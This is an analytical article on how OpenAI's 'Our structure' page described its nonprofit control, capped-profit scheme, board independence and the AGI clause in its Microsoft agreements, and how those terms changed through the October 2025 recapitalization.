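# OpenAI's "Our structure" page, 2023–2025: nonprofit control, capped profit and the AGI clause

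## What did the page promise in 2023?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the "Our structure" page on its website to explain who controls the company and who can profit from it. Until October 2025, OpenAI also explained there who would decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The wording was unusually important because the page had become the main public account of how a charity controlled a business that had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. The agreements behind this arrangement were private. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by law professors and former OpenAI employees against the company's restructuring plans, cites the page, and no contract, for its claim that Microsoft would have no right to AGI.

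Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded the charity OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit") in 2015 to develop AI without needing to earn a return. Backers pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived, according to *Non-profit motives*, a press article of November 2023. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders wanted billions for computing power and staff, so they created a company under the nonprofit ("the for-profit", at first named OpenAI LP) that could offer investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). When Brockman was asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not used the public benefit corporation, an existing legal form for companies with a social purpose, he answered that the company had needed to "custom-write" its rules, including capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

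OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2023 page used the same definition in the singular. The definition includes no test or threshold, so someone has to judge whether a given system qualifies, and OpenAI gave that job to the nonprofit's board.

Gizmodo dates the text to June 2023. Several outlets quoted it that November, around the time the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. Fortune (2024) found the same sentence on AGI still on the page in July 2024. The text had five provisions, which differed considerably in what backed them.

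### Control of the for-profit

OpenAI's first promise was that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit, which was "legally bound to pursue the Nonprofit's mission" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2023). TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the chain of companies through which the nonprofit held control. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the for-profit. Employees and most investors held their interests through a separate holding company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC.

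An economic interest is a claim on profits, and at OpenAI it gave investors no say in who ran the company. Neither Microsoft nor any other backer had a seat on the six-member board that hired and fired the chief executive (Fortune, 2023).

All this rested on ownership and contracts. In 2019 OpenAI announced that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the for-profit's obligation to the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". According to ProMarket, OpenAI also told investors in their agreements to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the for-profit was free to spend all of its cash on research and never pay anything out. Investors had therefore agreed in writing that the board could sacrifice their returns for safety.

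Legal control is only as useful as the board's ability to exercise it. In November 2023, the board used its power to dismiss Altman, so no provision on the page had legally failed. But the board then found that it needed the people who objected, and Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that these events are a sign the company may already have moved substantially away from its early commitments.

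### The directors' duty

Under the second provision, the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission because they sat on its board. The for-profit could make and distribute money only subject to that mission.

This provision had the firmest legal basis of the five, because it would have applied even if OpenAI had never published the page. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation define its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rule out "the private gain of any person". Delaware law makes that purpose binding. Not for Private Gain bases much of its argument on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the foundation's assets. An action that clearly threatens the purpose is beyond the corporation's powers, even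 if disinterested directors approve it.

OpenAI named humanity as the main beneficiary, but members of the public could not enforce the duty. Enforcement fell to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets. The duty bound the nonprofit's directors and reached the for-profit only because they controlled it. Not for Private Gain wrote in a follow-up letter that full management control gave the board the authority it needed to carry out its duties. Without that control, the duty would have bound directors who had no power over the technology.

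### A majority-independent board

OpenAI also promised that a majority of the directors would be independent. ProMarket notes that OpenAI defined "independent" narrowly, as having no equity in the for-profit. A full-time OpenAI executive could qualify under that definition.

The board of November 2023 consisted of three co-founders (Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). The outsiders were not a majority, so the board kept the promise of an independent majority only if at least one co-founder counted as independent, which required the narrow definition.

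Under the 2019 announcement, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at once, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Fortune described a stricter rule that barred anyone with a financial interest from all six seats, but OpenAI's own wording is the better guide, and it allowed some directors to hold stakes. The open letter describes board independence as a commitment OpenAI had made and cites no statute or investor contract for it. The commitment seems to have bound the nonprofit only as far as the nonprofit's own rules did.

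### Capped profit

The fourth provision limited what investors and employees could earn and sent everything above the limit to the nonprofit. The contractual caps varied between investors on a sliding scale, and the earliest backers could earn up to 100 times what they had invested.

The holder of a $10 million stake under a 100-fold cap can receive at most $1 billion. If the stake's share of the profits is $400 million, the holder keeps all of it, but if the share is $5 billion, the holder keeps $1 billion and the other $4 billion goes to the nonprofit.

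So the cap would limit returns only if OpenAI were extremely successful. The economist Luigi Zingales called the 100-fold limit "almost infinite return" on *Profit or Purpose*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode. OpenAI wrote in its 2019 announcement that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Both can be right, because a 100-fold cap doesn't restrain an ordinary technology company but matters a great deal for one that automates most of the economy.

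Later investors got lower multiples, and the terms for Microsoft, the largest of them, came out in the spring of 2026. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the charity's mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland. In court Musk's lawyer produced a memo of January 2023 from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board. It put the target return at $92 billion on a cumulative investment of about $13 billion, roughly seven times the money. A footnote, as GeekWire reported, added an increase of 20 percent a year starting in 2025. (The memo is Microsoft's summary of its terms for its own directors, so it is good evidence of the contract without being the contract.)

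Compounding makes the footnote important. Leaving aside a further adjustment for inflation, the target grows like this:

| Annual rises applied | Microsoft's target (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| None | $92.0 |
| One | $110.4 |
| Two | $132.5 |
| Three | $159.0 |
| Four | $190.8 |

Four rises of 20% multiply the target by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. After the same four rises, a 100-fold cap becomes about 207-fold, and the maximum return on the $10 million stake increases from $1 billion to about $2.07 billion.

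One objection is that a cap rising by 20 percent a year might never be reached. A growing company can eventually reach a fixed cap, but to catch up with a rising one it has to pay out enough, soon enough. Every year that OpenAI spends its cash on research, which the agreements allowed it to do indefinitely, further delays the nonprofit's share of the upside.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, gave the court figures for the whole arrangement (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to meet every investor's target. That sum included a $6.08 billion target for the nonprofit, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. This was a 100-fold return but only about 2.2 percent of the total, and Microsoft's target was about 15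 times the nonprofit's. The nonprofit would receive the "residual" OpenAI had promised it only after the $275 billion, and Schizer complained that each annual increase for investors reduced that residual.

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial. If the 20 percent rise applied to the full $275 billion, the threshold would not exceed that valuation until the seventh rise, in 2031. The comparison is rough, because a valuation is not a payout and investors in 2026 were pricing a company that had already dropped the caps. Still, it suggests that it is too strong to say the nonprofit would never have received the residual. The cap could have limited investors' returns if OpenAI had grown very fast and paid out early, but with slower growth or later payouts it could easily have become a formality. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the terms in court by pointing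 to the risk that the return could have been zero or negative.

The passages that the press quoted from the page in 2023 don't give a figure for the profit cap or mention its annual rise. A person who knew only those passages would naturally have assumed the cap was fixed. *Non-profit motives* reported the rise that November as the result of a rule change.

### AGI and the Microsoft licenses

OpenAI wrote in the fifth provision that the board "determines when we've attained AGI". After repeating the Charter's definition of AGI, it stated that such a system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", because those terms covered only pre-AGI technology. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* reproduced the passage in full.

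The page excluded an AGI system from Microsoft's licenses but did not take away Microsoft's rights to earlier models. Under that wording, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on the last pre-AGI model, but would have had no claim to the AGI system that followed. Summaries often overstate the exclusion. TechRepublic, for instance, says Microsoft's existing licenses would end once the board announced AGI.

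OpenAI could give the board the power to determine when AGI had arrived, because that was a matter of the nonprofit's own governance. The exclusion, however, depended on OpenAI's unpublished contracts with Microsoft, since a company cannot cancel a partner's rights by publishing a web page. The board was not a neutral judge, because a finding that AGI had arrived would have worked "to OpenAI's advantage", as Fortune observed. The page gave no one outside the company a role in making or checking that finding.

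The fifth provision completed a set of terms that were rather unfavorable to investors. According to *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI could reinvest all of its profits until it had built AGI, and the AGI was not meant to generate a financial return.

### Altman's testimony to the Senate

Altman had already made most of these promises in written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, a month before Gizmodo's date for the page. Altman wrote that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission" and listed safeguards that closely match the page's: a for-profit under the nonprofit's full control, directors with a duty to the mission, a majority-independent board, and legally binding limits on profits. The nonprofit would keep everything above those limits and use it to benefit humanity. Microsoft's directors had by then known about the 20 percent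 rise for four months. The testimony, as Not for Private Gain quotes it, does not mention the rise.

On AGI, the page only excluded Microsoft. Altman went further in his testimony, stating that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." The signatories of the open letter had good reason to look for a deed or contract that transferred future AGI to the nonprofit, but they cite none. They base the nonprofit's claim on its control of the for-profit and the exclusion of Microsoft. In their table of safeguards at risk, they therefore expected AGI to stop belonging to the nonprofit "by default" if that control ended.

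## How did the text change up to October 2025?

OpenAI kept the five provisions from 2023 on the page for more than two years and made only small edits around them. It replaced the whole text on October 28, 2025, when it completed a recapitalization that exchanged capped-profit interests for ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation (PBC).

The date printed on the page does not reliably show when OpenAI made small edits. A copy archived on July 29, 2023, which Not for Private Gain cites, is marked "updated June 28, 2023", and OpenAI left that date in place when it edited the page that December. The dates below therefore come from archived copies, press quotations and, for the directors, lists of who sat on the board at the time.

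| Change | Last evidence of the old version | First evidence of the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's label in the ownership diagram | Early December 2023 | Mid-December 2023 |
| New directors after Altman's return | November 2023 | March 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone joins the directors | March 2024 | July 12, 2024 |
| Zico Kolter joins the directors | July 12, 2024 | Undated quotation of the old text |
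| Adebayo Ogunlesi joins, Fidji Simo and Larry Summers leave | Undated quotation of the old text | Undated copy of the rewritten text |
| Microsoft's observer on the board | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Rewording of the AGI exclusion | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| Full rewrite | September 19, 2025 | October 28, 2025, or shortly after |

### The small edits

In early December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced it was looking into OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. The following weekend, OpenAI changed the diagram on its page to describe Microsoft as having a "minority economic interest" instead of being a "minority owner". OpenAI said it wanted to clarify Microsoft's position and that the underlying agreement had not changed, according to the Financial Times report reproduced in OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*.

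The new label was more accurate, because none of OpenAI's backers held ordinary shares. A Microsoft spokesperson had just made the same point, telling reporters that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry*, December 8, 2023). The timing suggests that regulators prompted the correction, as Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* concludes. But the CMA was asking whether either company had gained "material influence" or de facto control over the other. An investor can have influence without owning shares, so the edit can't have helped Microsoft much with that inquiry.

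On the same day, Microsoft's Brad Smith said the only change was that Microsoft would now have a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board. The reports on the diagram don't mention OpenAI adding the observer to the page, so it is unclear when, or whether, it did.

The list of directors changed more than the rest of the text. Of the six directors named in Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* in November 2023, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo appear in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's March 2024 chart, *OpenAI Board of Directors*. The newcomers were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Summers, Simo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman. Nakasone, a retired general, had joined by July. An undated quotation of the old text lists Kolter with Simo and Summers, so OpenAI added him before the rewrite. The rewritten page also lists Ogunlesi and omits Simo and Summers,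 but no dated copy shows when OpenAI made those three changes.

These changes mattered for AGI even though the rule stayed the same. Goldman (2024) observed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the board that would now decide when AGI had arrived was very different from the one before Altman's dismissal.

Goldman's July 12, 2024, quotation of the AGI provision matches the wording that journalists had printed in November 2023. In April 2025, Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cited the live page as its source for Microsoft's exclusion from AGI. On September 19, 2025, TechRepublic still described the definition of AGI, the board's power to determine it and the capped-profit diagram as current. Enlightened Spectator quotes a different sentence from OpenAI's website, which says AGI is "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements". It gives no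 date or page for the quotation, which has the same meaning as the provision, so this is weak evidence that the page was reworded.

### From the December 2024 proposal to the recapitalization

While the page stayed almost the same, OpenAI was planning to replace the structure described on it. The company had allowed for changes when it introduced capped profit in 2019, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", though it added that its commitment to the mission would hold regardless.

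In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published on December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

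OpenAI justified the change mostly by its need for capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. Five years later major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI said that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on being able to escape certain funding commitments or take their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

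This explains why OpenAI wanted to drop the profit caps but not, as the signatories of the open letter pointed out, why the nonprofit should stop running the business. On that point OpenAI argued only that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. If they were right, the change would only newly allow the board to favor investors at the mission's expense.

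The December post planned for the PBC to have "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". Not for Private Gain was therefore less fair to the proposal when it said, in a November 2025 update, that OpenAI had not committed to making the charitable mission the PBC's stated public benefit. The critics' stronger complaint was that a PBC's directors have to balance such a benefit against shareholders' interests.

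OpenAI withdrew half of the proposal on May 5, 2025. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC and also be a large shareholder in it. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees and other charities had petitioned both attorneys general to block the original plan.

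The same announcement ended capped profit. Altman told employees that caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition is a reason to think the cap matters less, because it makes any one company less likely to earn enough to reach its cap. But a cap that investors rarely reach also costs them little, so competition alone is no reason to abolish it. The need to raise money is a better explanation. Altman wrote in the same letter that serving everyone would require hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

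On September 11, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, valued the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion, while OpenAI's understanding with Microsoft was still non-binding. When the recapitalization closed on October 28, the stake was worth about $130 billion. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is probably the best argument for the exchange from the nonprofit's side, because under the old terms it could have waited indefinitely for profits above the caps.

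### Has the nonprofit "always" been in control?

The rewritten *Our structure* states that the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit". This is correct as a statement about legal control since 2019. The December 2024 proposal never took effect, and it also described the existing for-profit as "controlled by the non-profit".

But for a little over four months, OpenAI's published plan was for the PBC to run and control the business instead. The current page does not mention that plan.

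OpenAI could reply that the December post never said outright that the nonprofit would lose control. The nonprofit was going to hold shares, which usually carry votes. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which might have helped it resist a takeover bid by Musk. So whether the nonprofit would keep control may have been less settled that winter than the December wording suggested.

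OpenAI's later statements make this defense hard to sustain. In a letter to California's attorney general dated May 15, 2025, OpenAI wrote that the board "decided this month" that the nonprofit would remain in control. The May 5 announcement also called it a "decision for the nonprofit to retain control". The board would hardly have needed to make that decision if losing control had never been a possibility. The nonprofit did stay in control, but "always" is misleading about what OpenAI intended.

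### The 2023 and October 2025 texts compared

None of the five provisions survived in its 2023 wording.

| 2023 provision | Text since October 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit fully controls the for-profit | The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time | Reworded |
| Directors owe their duty to the charity's mission, and profit is subject to it | The PBC must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders | Replaced |
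| A majority of directors are independent and hold no equity | A list of independent directors plus Altman, with no promise of a majority and no definition of independence | Gone as a promise |
| Returns are capped, and the nonprofit receives the rest | All holders own the same type of ordinary stock | Replaced |
| The board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses exclude it | Nothing on who determines AGI or on Microsoft's license | Gone |

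OpenAI changed how the nonprofit controls the company, as well as the wording. The nonprofit used to govern through a wholly owned management company. The Foundation now relies on "special voting and governance rights" in a company where it owns about a quarter of the stock. In May 2025, Not for Private Gain noted press reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors. The new text gives the Foundation that power.

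In the 2023 text, OpenAI wrote that the directors' duty to the mission took precedence over profit. In the new text, it writes that the mission and commercial success advance "together". The page is now a weaker guide to the legal position on this point, because it omits conditions on the mission that the attorneys general obtained.

The missing AGI provision could also mislead a reader about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights still depended on AGI under the October 2025 agreement, which added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) dates the clause's apparent end to April 27, 2026, about six months after OpenAI removed the subject from the page.

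### Who owns OpenAI now?

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, or about $135 billion at the same valuation, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, about $235 billion.

Microsoft became a minority owner of OpenAI less than two years after OpenAI had stopped calling it a "minority owner". Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained an equity stake that could be a windfall. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, so the stake doesn't let Microsoft choose them.

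These percentages are for a single day. If OpenAI sells new shares to raise money, each existing holder's percentage falls unless that holder buys some of the new shares.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later at a set price. The warrant runs for 15 years and gives the Foundation shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold. The further the price is above that level, the more equity the Foundation receives. OpenAI describes the test as applying to the price at expiration, so the Foundation would apparently receive nothing if the price reached 12 times its starting level by 2035 but fell back to 8 times by 2040.

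NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below* puts the threshold at a valuation of about $5 trillion in 2040. However, the condition is a tenfold rise in the share price, so if OpenAI issues many new shares before then, the company will have to be worth more than $5 trillion to meet it.

OpenAI has not said how much equity the warrant could bring. A spokesperson told NBC News that the company could not give a specific figure because the stake "will scale with performance". The page describes it only as "significant additional equity". Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that nobody outside the company could tell what "significant" meant.

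### What did the nonprofit give up?

The nonprofit was previously entitled to everything investors could not receive because of the caps on their returns. It now receives a fixed share of the company's gains, however large they are, until the warrant pays out.

Suppose OpenAI pays out nothing until 2040 and then distributes $10 trillion at once. The targets in the 2023 agreement totaled $275 billion, including $6.08 billion for the nonprofit. If those targets had stayed fixed, the nonprofit would receive its $6.08 billion plus the remaining $9.725 trillion, or about $9.73 trillion.

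But Microsoft's target rose by 20 percent a year from 2025. If all the targets rose at that rate, 16 increases would multiply them by about 18.5 (1.2¹⁶). The $275 billion would become about $5.08 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive about $5.03 trillion. A 26 percent stake would bring it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added.

The comparison comes out differently for a smaller payout:

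| Total payout in 2040 | Old right, fixed targets | Old right, targets rising 20% a year | New 26% stake, without the warrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $0.73 trillion | At most $0.11 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $5.03 trillion | $2.60 trillion |

The figures leave out investors who joined after the 2023 agreement, the adjustment for inflation and any dilution of the Foundation's stake. The 20 percent rise also may not have applied to every investor. Even so, the figures show what the disagreement is about. With rising targets, the old right would have been worth more than a 26 percent stake only if the payout in 2040 exceeded about $6.7 trillion. With fixed targets, that threshold drops to about $363 billion.

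The nonprofit gained a valuable asset that doesn't depend on OpenAI making extraordinary profits, but gave up much of its claim on those profits if they come. The caps existed because of that possibility. A person familiar with the structure told the Financial Times in 2023 that it made sense only because OpenAI thought the gains from AGI could exceed the caps.

Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests and sold them too cheaply. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Whether he is right depends on how likely a multitrillion-dollar payout was, how soon it would have come and how fast the targets were rising. OpenAI answers that the board had independent financial advisors and approved the terms unanimously,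 and that the warrant will give the Foundation more if the company does extremely well. In the $10 trillion example, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26 to about 50 percent to match the nonprofit's old right to profits with rising targets.

OpenAI also writes that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". At the closing, Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's. The Foundation will become the largest beneficiary only if the warrant pays out, Microsoft sells shares, or Microsoft's percentage falls faster than the Foundation's.

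## Who decided when AGI had been reached, and what did Microsoft lose?

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, though its shares in the recapitalized company do not. According to OpenAI's page, the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The rights came from contracts that the two companies kept private and renegotiated several times. The table separates the known contract terms from what OpenAI's page or the press added.

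| Agreement | Who decides | Test | Consequence for Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | The nonprofit's board, according to OpenAI's later page | The Charter's definition, written into the contract | Licenses cover only pre-AGI technology |
| January 2023 | The nonprofit's board, according to the page | Reported: systems able to earn about $100 billion for early investors | No license to an AGI system, according to the page |
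| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Undisclosed | Loses exclusivity, research methods and the revenue share, but keeps models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Reportedly no one | Reportedly none | Payments and the model license run to fixed dates |

### The 2019 contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power but that building a product "would mean changing our focus". It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them.

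The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short post in The Verge, quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is the same one OpenAI gave on its page. The post doesn't describe a procedure for applying the definition. The best evidence that the board had the final word is still the page, which OpenAI wrote alone some four years after the contract.

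At first Microsoft had fairly little to lose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarized the agreements in her summary judgment order, *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants* (2026). Microsoft's $1 billion bought a right to up to $20 billion of profits. A separate Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement made Microsoft the exclusive cloud supplier and gave it an exclusive license to commercialize one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not open-source that model. If the board had declared AGI in 2020, Microsoft would have lost the prospect of later licenses but not much existing business.

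The companies expanded Microsoft's intellectual property rights in March 2021 and again in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and the AGI clause had become a serious commercial risk for Microsoft.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the 2023 agreement contained a much more specific test. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test supplemented the older definition, so a system would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the money.

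The court record makes the figure of about $100 billion credible. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment. These add up to the $92 billion in Brad Smith's memo, which leaves about $8 billion for the other early investors. But the judge's summary of the agreements mentions no AGI test, so the claim that the contract used the sum to define AGI still rests on The Information's reporting.

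The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI would not have needed to earn $100 billion before declaring AGI, but someone would have had to forecast that its systems could. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a forecast of $100 billion would have been easy to dispute.

The threshold may also have been rising. The court's order attaches the 20 percent annual increase to the $60 billion from the 2023 investment, starting in January 2025. On that reading Microsoft's total entitlement would have grown as follows:

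- January 2025: $72 billion + $32 billion = $104 billion
- January 2026: $86.4 billion + $32 billion = $118.4 billion
- January 2028: $124.4 billion + $32 billion = $156.4 billion

(If the increase had applied to the whole $92 billion, the 2028 figure would be $190.8 billion.) A test tied to the investors' maximum entitlement would have become harder to pass each January. The contract may instead have fixed the number at its 2023 level, and The Information's "about $100 billion" doesn't settle this.

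OpenAI's page never mentioned a profit test. Anyone relying on the page in 2024 would have concluded that the board could cut Microsoft off as soon as a system met the Charter's definition of AGI. If The Information was right, the board could have announced that a model outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft would have lost nothing until the model could also generate the returns owed to OpenAI's investors.

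The Information also reported, citing one unnamed source, that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If "any" included AGI, the exclusion that OpenAI's page stated without qualification would have had no effect on Microsoft's access for the rest of the decade. The report can't be checked against the contract, which the companies had not published.

In 2023 the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked about how the arrangement might end, in a hypothetical that Willison quotes. OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. The investors complain, but they have "no legal recourse" because they agreed to this. The profit test, which became known later, set a similar order of events, since Microsoft would lose its access only once OpenAI's systems could repay it in full. But Levine's investors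 are paid before OpenAI leaves, whereas under the reported wording Microsoft could have lost access to the technology while its returns were only forecast.

### Was the board the right judge?

The obvious problem was the definition of AGI. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, observed that people disagree about what AGI looks like and whether it is possible. The contract's definition is narrower than most because it is about work, but it is still ambiguous. A system might do every desk job better than people but be unable to do any manual work. Whether it outperforms humans at "most" valuable work would then depend on whether physical labor counts and whether jobs are weighted by wages, hours or number of workers.

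A defender of the board could reply that directors routinely make important decisions without a formula, and that a precise test can easily measure the wrong thing. The $100 billion test seems to me a good example of measuring the wrong thing, though it was probably never meant to measure intelligence.

A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that falls far short of AGI, or build AGI but be unable to charge much for it because competitors had built it too.

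Because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, the board also had a reason to do so early. But the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission, not the company's revenue, and Microsoft could have challenged a weak declaration in court. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's data centers to train its models, so a premature declaration would have caused a dispute with its main supplier. The profit test, if it existed as reported, would have made an early declaration harder still.

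Musk's 2024 complaint raised the opposite worry, that the board as reshaped after November 2023 might never declare AGI, leaving Microsoft with a license to technology it should not have had. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft makes this more plausible and an early declaration less so. OpenAI had a financial motive to declare AGI eventually, and that motive would have grown as it found other suppliers. Still, the lack of any declaration was the more serious worry in 2024. Microsoft had the money and the contractual standing to fight a declaration that came too early. It would have had no reason to complain if the declaration never came, and the page gave nobody else a way to make the board consider the question.

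The trial did not resolve it either. AGI came up constantly, but the lawyers hardly discussed it directly. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, The Information reported on the day of closing arguments.

### What changed in October 2025?

Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of their new agreement in a joint statement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, on the day the recapitalization closed. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration.

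It is easy to misread what verification would have done to Microsoft's license, because the agreement treats models and research methods differently:

- **Models and products.** Microsoft's rights run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification does not end them.
- **Research methods.** Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

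Model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models do not count as research, so Microsoft would keep those after verification. But the companies do count "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. If OpenAI built an AGI system and used it only internally, for instance to do AI research, Microsoft's right to that system would apparently end when the panel verified it. Microsoft would have the same system through 2032 if OpenAI sold it to customers.

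The companies also tied other terms to AGI, but with different triggers. Microsoft's exclusive IP rights and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through Azure, its cloud service, last "until" AGI, but the companies did not specify whether that means declaration or verification. The revenue share lasts until verification. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, but if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so, its models must stay under a computing limit until OpenAI *declares* AGI. Read literally, these terms mean that if OpenAI declared AGI and the panel rejected the declaration, the limit on Microsoft's models would lapse but OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft its share.

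The panel dealt well with the worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, since OpenAI could no longer end its obligations by its own declaration alone. It did much less about the worry that OpenAI would never declare AGI. Under the published terms, the panel only checks declarations OpenAI has already made, and neither Microsoft nor the public can ask it to assess a model.

The joint statement also does not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, or whether they would apply the Charter's definition, the reported profit test or something new. These omissions are a fair ground for criticism because each company had a large stake in the result. If the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its access to research methods. A panel chosen by OpenAI might agree too quickly, while one that Microsoft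 could block might never agree. The word "independent" doesn't show which of these risks the companies had addressed.

### A declaration in 2028

Suppose OpenAI starts selling a new model in early 2028 and declares it to be AGI. Under the new arrangement, the panel verifies the declaration on June 30. Under the old one, the board makes its determination the same day. The old terms used here are from OpenAI's page, and the full 2023 contract may have differed.

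| | Old terms, as the page gave them | October 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AGI model | No license | License through 2032 |
| Earlier models | License continues | License through 2032 |
| Research methods | No separate rule | Rights end on June 30, 2028 |
| Revenue share | AGI model excluded | Ends |
| Exclusive rights | AGI model excluded | End |

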